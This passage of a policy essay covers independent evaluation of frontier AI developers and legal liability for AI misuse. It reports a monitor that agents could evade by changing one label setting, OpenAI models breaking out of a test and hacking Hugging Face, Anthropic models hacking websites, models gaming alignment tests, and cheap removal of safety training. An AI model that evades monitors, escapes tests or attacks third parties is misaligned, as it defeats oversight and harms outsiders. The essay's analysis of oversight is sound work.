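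This arrangement also fits poorly with standards that the industry has endorsed. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, asks its members to avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

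METR has much weaker financial ties to AI developers. It relies mainly on donations, declines gifts from employees of frontier developers, and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. However, developers give it large numbers of free tokens, the units by which they charge for using their models.

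In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with access similar to a staff member's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

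Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also receives free tokens worth a great deal of money. Some of its funding has come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, although Gyges admits to having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant its money to reach METR. METR has about 35 employees to monitor a company of thousands, and Anthropic can dismiss them.

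The last point is the strongest, because METR could replace lost tokens with donated money, but no donor can buy it a place inside Anthropic. That gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody mentions it. But Gyges wrote in September, and in November METR publicly questioned the wording of Anthropic's August risk report. METR is evidently willing to publish things that are awkward for Anthropic. Nobody knows yet whether it would publish something ruinous to the company, or whether Anthropic would let it stay if it did.

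A government institute does not need money from anyone connected with the industry. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, and a developer that finds it too strict cannot hire a more lenient one. But the institute works with developers by agreement, so they decide what it may test, and it has no legal power to block a release. Governments also have their own interests. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services.

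| | Contractor (Accenture) | Non-profit (METR inside Anthropic) | Government institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Weak: Anthropic chose it | Weak: Anthropic chose it | Partial: the developer can refuse, but cannot pick another |
| Payment | Weak: Anthropic pays | Fairly strong: donors pay, developers give tokens | Strong: taxpayers pay |
| Access | Partial: inside the company, but with no agreed standard | Strong: close to an employee's | Partial: whatever the developer agrees to |
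| Publication | Unclear: no standard for what it must report | Partial: no veto, but redactions | Partial: depends on the agreement |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Neither METR nor the institute yet has both good access and independent selection. METR has the most access but works at Anthropic's invitation, while the institute is harder to replace but gets only the access it can negotiate.

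### The terms of working inside a developer

Charnock and colleagues call METR's arrangement an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. This access lets them find faults that no outside test would reveal. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The system watched only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, and an agent could avoid it altogether by changing a single setting that altered the label. A reviewer who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this.

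The terms of an assessor's contract matter as much as whether it works outside the company. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the investigators got six days on site. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

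Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever the developer's own risk assessors see, and that developers explain any request they refuse. They prefer a continuous presence to occasional visits, partly because a company that decides when to invite reviewers can do so when it expects a good result. Other industries already have inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

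A long stay creates a different risk, because people who share an office for a year tend to become friends. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having their colleagues outside the company review their findings. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a developer. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year after leaving the job before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

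METR's publication terms have varied from job to job. In its pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, it could publish without their approval. Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. For the assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and say whether the conclusions depended on it. This right matters because without it, readers cannot tell whether the company has cut anything from a report.

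Amodei has proposed letting developers redact sensitive security, legal and commercial information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. However, almost any bad news about a product could be described as "commercially sensitive". Someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes over what the term covers, and nobody currently has that role.

An evaluator also needs a way to escalate concerns that the developer does not resolve. METR's public account of the March exercise does not mention a formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault, though the company did act quickly on some serious ones. Charnock and colleagues propose sending unresolved concerns first to a senior safety employee, then to the board or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to the government. These steps make it harder for a company to release a model before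 its directors have heard the objection, though none of them gives the evaluator a veto.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several proposals would turn outside assessment into a regulated business. The state would decide the level of safety it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology too poorly to write good rules and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers, they say, would be closer to the work, and competition would push them to improve.

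Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law passed in spring 2026 under which the state may approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Their certificates would help companies in court. A California bill backed by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, failed this session.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their environmental auditors in the same way, as Wall Street's bond issuers did their rating agencies, and Becker and Milbourn's study suggests that competition among assessors could make the problem worse. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they assess the risk.

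The defenders' case starts with how little outsiders can find out now. Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) points out that no independent body would have uncovered the three hacking incidents involving Anthropic's models if the company had kept quiet. They argue that a legal requirement would create a profession that would draw engineers and auditors out of the AI companies and give insurers something to rely on. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the proposal.

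Their article compares verifiers to financial auditors but does not address who should choose and pay them. Their best available answer is that a verifier could lose its licence to operate for passing dangerous models, which would cost it far more than one unhappy client. But this threat deters leniency only if someone checks the verifier's work. Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval to work, and most of them still filed false readings when the plants were paying them.

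Brundage and colleagues propose a body to inspect AI auditors, modelled on the one that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They also want standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Public companies still pay their own auditors, and few people think company accounts are worthless, so payment by the client can work reasonably well when a strict inspector oversees the auditors. But accounts are easier to check than safety findings, so I would not rely on inspection alone when a government could also assign the auditors.

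### What American laws and bills require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will make large developers publish a safety framework, as California's SB 53 has done since January 2026. Both laws also require them to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California requires developers to summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

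Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The statute requires each developer to "retain a third party" to conduct the audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, so a company could pass and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about a model.

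The federal bills go further, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Who examines the developer? | Can the government block a model under it? |
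|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework, report incidents | No outside assessor required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents | No outside assessor required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | An auditor the developer retains | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | As introduced in July, audits by licensed organisations | Licensed organisations, typically chosen by the developer | Yes, in the revised version |
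| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release of an advanced model | The federal regulator | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside AI companies | Government evaluators | Yes |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator with the power to block a model would have considerable freedom in deciding when to do so. The MONITOR Act makes the most fundamental change, because a developer would need approval before going ahead, rather than being free to proceed until someone objects. The SAFE AI Act would give assessors an employee's access and a government salary, which no current arrangement does. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has one Republican backer.

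If a regulator had to approve a model's release, the developer would no longer have the final say. The assessment could still be wrong, as it was when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

### Whether there is anything to audit against

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits before the science is ready for them. She writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so an auditor who certified them would be giving authority to guesses.

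Cotra is right about the hardest questions, but an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, counted the answers correctly and kept the safeguards switched on. Such checks do find errors, as when METR discovered a miscounted survey answer. An auditor cannot yet certify that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction with four levels of assurance. They say that the top two, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

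Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy good practices, and scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra's employer, METR, does this kind of investigation, so she has an interest in the idea, but publishing the evidence would let readers judge METR too.

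Independence also matters more when the science is unsettled. Two competent people could read the same evidence differently, so it matters more who chose the assessor.

### Whether outsiders endanger secrets

Developers reasonably worry that outsiders will leak their methods or let someone steal a model. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving it access to public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

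Bringing evaluators into the building can reduce this risk, because the company does not have to send credentials over the internet and can log what evaluators do on company laptops. Courts use a similar method in patent disputes, where experts read a rival's source code on a supervised computer and cannot take copies. An evaluator who must wait a year before joining a competitor may also pose less risk than an engineer with no such restriction.

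Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an evaluator's notes too. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites one takes on a risk that more secretive competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such demands. Legally requiring every large developer to undergo outside assessment would solve more of the problem, since none of them could avoid the risk by keeping assessors out.

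### Whether oversight favours the large firms that ask for it

Some of the loudest calls for oversight come from the companies it would cover. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The suspicion is that large companies want rules they can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

Fixed costs favour larger developers. New York's law spares start-ups because it applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. For a developer just above that threshold, a hypothetical $5 million annual audit would cost about 1 per cent of revenue. For Anthropic, at the rate it was earning in the first half of 2026, the same audit would cost about 0.015 per cent.

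I worry more about another kind of capture, in which large firms ask for oversight and then help weaken it. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass, but it would also have had to comply with whatever passed.

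A company's request for a rule is a poor reason to accept or reject it. The rule's design matters more. If each large developer paid a levy in proportion to its revenue into a common pool, and a public body used the money to pay assessors it assigned, smaller companies would pay less and no developer could choose its own assessor.

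## How responsibility for misuse is divided between developers, deployers and users

However well outsiders check the evidence, developers will sometimes release models that people use to hurt others. The user, the developer and the deployer may all share responsibility for such downstream misuse, meaning harmful use by someone other than the developer. The user is the most obvious one to blame, having done the harm, but the developer judged the model safe enough to release. Often there is also a deployer, a business that built a product on the model and decided how to set it up.

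### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People are causally responsible for a harm if their conduct contributed to it, morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, and legally responsible if a court can make them pay or a state can punish them. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. The company that made a getaway car contributed to the bank robbery, but nobody blames it. An employer may have to pay for a crash that its driver caused, even if it chose and trained the driver with care. A developer that recklessly releases a model deserves blame even if the model happens to harm no one, although there is then no victim to sue it.

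Compensation has to be divided among the responsible parties, but blame does not. Two people who plan a murder together can both be fully to blame, so a user's guilt does not reduce the developer's. A victim who has lost $10 million, however, can recover only $10 million, so someone has to decide how much each party pays.

There are five main grounds for giving a party a share:

| Ground | What it means | What would increase a developer's share |
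|---|---|---|
| Contribution | How much the party's conduct added to the harm or made it more likely | The model did work that the user could not have done or found elsewhere |
| Foreseeability | Whether a careful party in the same position would have expected this kind of harm | The developer's own red team had produced the same result |
| Knowledge | What the party actually knew about the danger or the person | Staff had read the user's conversations |
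| Power to prevent | What the party could have done about it, and at what cost | The developer could have closed the account |
| Benefit | What the party gained from the activity that led to the harm | The developer launched early to win customers |

Knowledge of misuse is a poor basis for blame on its own, because a company could shrink its share by never looking at what its users do. Foreseeability avoids this problem because it depends on what a careful company would have found. Benefit is the weakest reason for blame, since an electricity company earns money from a counterfeiter's printing press without doing anything wrong. Benefit is a better reason for deciding who should pay for accidents that are nobody's fault, because people who profit from a risky activity have less claim to be spared the cost than bystanders do.

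### The argument from the user's free choice

After the US Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit against American gun companies in 2025, a lawyer for one of them welcomed the ruling that "we are not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product", as the ABA Journal quotes him. An AI developer could defend itself in a similar way:

1. A person who misuses a model freely and knowingly chooses to do harm.
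2. When someone freely and knowingly chooses to do harm, those who only supplied the means are not responsible for it.
3. A developer that releases a model only supplies the means.
4. Therefore the developer is not responsible for the harm.

The second premise draws support from *Causation in the Law* (1959), in which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that ordinary people and judges usually trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed act and no further. The third premise has defenders in the AI industry. Jess Miers, a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, has argued that users should answer for a chatbot's output because it depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", according to Nover's *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*.

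The first premise is true of a terrorist but not of everyone who does harm with a chatbot's help. Some users are children, and some are mentally ill. A chatbot can also influence a user's choice to do harm. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband before writing her a "personalized plan" to kill him. If that is true, her decision was less free than the argument requires, partly because of the chatbot.

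The second premise is too strong. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said he will stab his wife shares the blame for the stabbing, even though the man made a free choice. A defender could adopt a narrower rule, under which a supplier shares responsibility only if it knew about the buyer's plan or neglected a reasonable precaution. That rule is much more plausible, but it no longer clears developers in general, because each one's responsibility would depend on what it knew and did.

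The third premise is truer of a model that people download than of one they use over the internet. The developer of a downloaded model is like a hardware shop that sells a crowbar and never sees it again. A hosted model writes a new answer for each user on the developer's computers, while the developer's filters screen the conversation. Its developer is more like a locksmith who goes out to each caller, and we expect a locksmith to consider whether the caller has a right to open the door.

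The best reason to be lenient with developers is to protect the freedom of people who don't misuse their tools. If a toolmaker were liable for every crime its customers committed, it would deny useful tools to many honest people. Matt Perault, a professor at the University of North Carolina whom Nover cites, warned that AI companies might have to narrow their products drastically if any user's prompt could lead to a lawsuit. That would be a serious loss, and it is a reason to hold developers to reasonable care instead of making them liable for every misuse.

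### A jailbreak and a disabled filter

Suppose a user gets past a hosted model's safeguards and obtains help with a poison. Most of the blame is the user's, because they meant to do harm and worked to evade the safeguards. But the developer could foresee that somebody would try, since it pays people to look for jailbreaks, and it could have blocked the request or closed the account. Its share of the blame therefore depends mostly on how good the safeguards were. If specialists need 40 hours to get past them, as one specialist said of Anthropic's biology filters, the developer has a decent defence. That defence is much weaker if the user's trick had been circulating for a month and the developer had not fixed it.

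Suppose a deployer switches off working safeguards because its customers complain about false alarms. The deployer makes the decision, profits from it, and knows its customers better than the developer does. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Nover that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may have a claim against the developer, depending on how much the deployer changed the model.

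A developer that lets customers turn off a safety filter keeps some responsibility for misuse, because it chose to offer that option. It acts carefully if it lets only vetted laboratories turn off a biology filter and tells them what the filter was blocking. If it offers the setting to any paying customer, it leaves the safety decision to people it has not vetted. The developer also judged the model safe on the assumption that the filters were on, so it should have considered what would happen without them.

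### Open weights and marginal risk

Misuse of an open-weight model may involve three parties: a developer who publishes the weights, someone who removes the model's refusals and posts the altered copy, and someone else who uses that copy to commit a crime. The second may be a hobbyist who dislikes refusals and means no harm.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot claim that misuse was unforeseeable. In 2023, researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200. The developer could have prevented all misuse of the weights by withholding them, but it has no power to prevent misuse after publication.

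How much the developer contributed to the crime depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what was already possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses textbooks and existing models to carry out an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If a new release raises the chance to 1.2 per cent, its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, or an expected $20 million a year. The total expected damage is then $120 million a year, but $100 million of that was expected without the release.

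Comparing a model with what is already available is the right way to decide whether releasing it makes the world more dangerous. A test showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen is weak evidence of added danger if a search engine can find the same explanation. But the result depends on what counts as already available, and the developer usually decides that. The developer should compare the model with what people can actually get, and assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals.

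Marginal risk is also a bad way of dividing blame when several developers act at once. If two companies publish equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully say that the other model would have been available anyway. By this reasoning, each release has a marginal risk of zero, yet together they raise the chance of an attack. American courts have faced the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They have still held a person who negligently started one of the fires liable.

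Supporters of open weights argue that the marginal risk is often small and the benefits are large. Researchers can examine the model, small companies can build on it, and defenders can run it on private data. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, said in its reply to the AI Safety Index that its customers can set their own controls. It also objected to a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and told Axios that open models are a check on their power.

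Mistral's reply is convincing for its customers. A bank that runs a model on its own servers has chosen to control the safeguards, knows what the model is for and will suffer if it goes wrong, so the bank should take over much of the responsibility. The reply is not convincing for a criminal who downloads the same file, because the criminal also decides which controls to build in. The worry about concentrated power is fair, but it concerns who should judge a model's safety and does not make any particular release safe. These benefits may well outweigh the risk for a model that adds little to what is already available. The case for openness weakens as a model gets further ahead of the alternatives, because its release then adds more danger.

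### An agent that does harm nobody asked for

AI agents can also do damage when nobody has misused them. For example, a company might ask an agent to test its website for weaknesses, and the agent might break into someone else's site. Something similar happened when Anthropic's models hacked real websites during evaluations, and when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

The argument from free choice does not apply when an AI agent causes harm that no person chose. The developer trained the behaviour, usually without meaning to, and is best placed to correct it. The deployer decided which passwords, payment cards and systems the agent could use. The user may have given a careless instruction. If an agent with a modest task and sensible permissions starts attacking strangers, most of the responsibility should fall on the developer. A deployer that gives an agent unlimited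 access to its own bank account should bear much of any resulting loss. In a developer's own tests, the developer is also the deployer and the user, so it bears all the responsibility.

Contracts may divide the losses differently. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, which excludes third parties such as the owner of a hacked website.

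### Negligence and other people's crimes

In the United States, a victim who sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the victim suffered damage that the law compensates. To prove causation, the victim must ordinarily show that the harm would not have happened without the failure. The connection between the two must also be close enough for the law to recognise, which lawyers call proximate cause.

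Reasonable care depends partly on the cost of precautions. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a filter would cost a developer $1 million and cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by half a percentage point, it would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be careless. The probability is the hardest part for an AI developer to estimate, because it comes from the same uncertain tests the developer uses to judge whether a model is safe to release.

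The developer's lawyers will probably argue that the user's crime was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the legal connection between the developer's conduct and the harm. This legal form of the free-choice argument often succeeds, but American courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors without working locks cannot escape liability for a burglary on the grounds that the burglar chose to commit it.

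The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court upheld a verdict against the station because the station could have foreseen that young listeners would drive recklessly. A developer that designed safeguards specifically against bioterrorism would struggle to argue that bioterrorism was unforeseeable. It could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable and that the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

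### Defective design and the exception for guns

Victims can also claim that a model is a defective product. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Plaintiffs have made such claims against chatbot companies partly because claims about harmful speech face constitutional objections and perhaps a defense under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

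The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the company plausibly owed a duty of care (Quinn Emanuel, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). The court did not find that the company had caused the death. Because the case involved harm to the user himself, it does not settle what a developer owes to a stranger whom a user attacks.

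An injured third party might find it easier to show that a safer design existed if the developer sells the same weights in two configurations, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The more guarded configuration shows that such a design is feasible. The developer would answer that the looser one is for vetted professionals who need it, and a court would have to weigh the benefit to them against the added danger. Documents written for a release could be important evidence because they record which alternatives the company considered.

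Makers of other dangerous products have mostly avoided paying for their customers' crimes. According to *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025), Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005 after a series of lawsuits against gun companies over harm that other people did with their products. The Act applies the free-choice argument to one industry by treating a criminal's deliberate shot as the only proximate cause of the injury, even when the gun has a design defect.

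The immunity has exceptions. Under one, victims can sue a gun maker that "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing firearms if the violation was a proximate cause of their harm, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains. Mexico tried to use this exception against companies whose guns had reached its drug cartels. The Congressional Research Service reports that an appeals court let the case go ahead on the theory that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory in June 2025, but the ruling left the exception in place, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School had relied on the exception to sue Remington over its advertising,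 and the case settled for $73 million in 2022.

AI developers have no statute like the one that gives gun makers immunity. One argument for a similar law is that most users of AI models, like most users of guns, break no laws. The case for immunity is weaker where the developer has more control. The developer of a hosted model can often see who is using it and stop it from responding, which a gun maker cannot do with a gun it has sold. Developers of open weights are in much the same position as gun makers after a sale, except that there is usually no dealer to check who receives the model.

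### Lawsuits over violence by ChatGPT users

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September 2026 OpenAI was facing more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injuries and deaths that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. The largest group concerns Tumbler Ridge, a mining town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in February. The Wall Street Journal reported that months before the attack, OpenAI had considered warning the police about her graphic conversations with ChatGPT about mass violence. OpenAI closed her account instead, and she opened another.

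Thirty more plaintiffs, including survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, sued OpenAI on 2 September, bringing the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to tell the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They also accuse the company of assisting and encouraging her. British Columbia has filed its own suit in California. Its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

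The plaintiffs' strongest argument is that OpenAI's leaders had discussed this person before the crime, whereas most companies learn of a customer's crime only afterwards. But knowing about violent conversations is different from knowing about a plan, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will see many violent fantasies that lead to nothing. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that a warning would have changed the outcome, since that depends on what the police would have done.

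American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its users, and the plaintiffs can answer that people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist.

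OpenAI has less prior knowledge to account for in the lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed in the shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A woman he injured has filed a separate federal suit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

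These are allegations, and they concern a different kind of danger from the engineered pathogens and cyberattacks that safety frameworks cover. The claims about warnings also concern what OpenAI did after release, when it could watch its users and respond. A developer can therefore reasonably decide to release a model and still become responsible for harm by ignoring what it learns later.

### The White House proposal

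The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, would stop states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted by Fox News. The framework does not change anyone's liability by itself, because it is a set of proposals for Congress to enact, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains.

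The law firm Alston & Bird notes that it is unclear what the clause would override. Penalising a developer might mean only fining or prosecuting it, or it might include letting a victim sue for damages. The framework would let states keep enforcing their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

A deeper problem, Tran (2026) argues in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, is that a chatbot's harmful output comes from both the design and the user. Suppose a state requires developers to block known jailbreaks, and a user commits a crime with one that a developer failed to block. The state would say it is punishing the developer for bad design, while the developer would say it is being punished for the user's crime. Tran expects such a challenge to fail against narrow requirements, such as California's rule that companion chatbots must have a procedure for users in crisis.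 Broader duties to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards would be more vulnerable, so legislators might avoid writing them.

The privacy group EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) accuses the administration of putting corporate interests above the public's. The proposed liability clause does rest on a sound principle, that a developer that took proper care should not be liable for a stranger's crime. But ordinary negligence law already reflects that principle, so the clause would make a difference mainly if it also protected careless developers.

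### Duties and damages in the European Union

European law deals with duties and compensation separately. The AI Act sets companies' duties, and regulators enforce them with fines. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, which use a system in their work.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider then loses that role for that system. It must still help the new provider under the version of the law in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes amendments from 2026, for instance by disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into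 a high-risk one.

Ordinary deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, have competent people oversee it, and report risks and incidents, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

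Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if they give the model away. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not say who takes over these duties when somebody else modifies a model. The European Commission's guidelines address this by treating a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

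This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Someone who removes a model's refusals for $200 uses far less than a third of its training compute, so they don't become a new provider, even though this is the change that matters most for misuse. The original developer remains the only company with duties to manage the model's systemic risks.

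The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and the directive's preamble says that courts should treat an AI provider as a manufacturer.

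A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. American courts can give disclaimers more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a false statement ChatGPT made about him, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because of ChatGPT's disclaimers, as Quinn Emanuel notes.

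The directive is less clear about deliberate misuse. Its preamble describes foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude making a poison. But the preamble also says that a manufacturer stays fully liable when a third party exploits a security flaw that made the product defective. A jailbreak resembles both unlawful use and the exploitation of a security flaw. A victim would argue that the attacker exploited a defective filter, and the developer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect a filter that never fails. The developer could add that it is not liable merely because a model's answer contained a dangerous fact, since the directive does not count information as a product. European courts have not yet settled these questions.

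The rules are easier to apply to an agent that misbehaves on its own. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it would not compensate a customer whose agent wasted money. It would probably also not cover a model that escaped from a test before its developer had put it on the market or into commercial use.

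Liability is also harder to assign for open-weight models. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university could probably rely on this exemption, but a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers might not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. A hobbyist who posts an altered model for free would probably not be liable, which leaves the victim to claim against the original developer. The developer would argue that the model was safe when published, and the victim would answer that its safeguards were defective from the start because anybody could remove them for $200.

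The directive also helps victims to prove their cases. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the developer can try to rebut this. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew, so failing to run an obvious test does not give a developer this defence.

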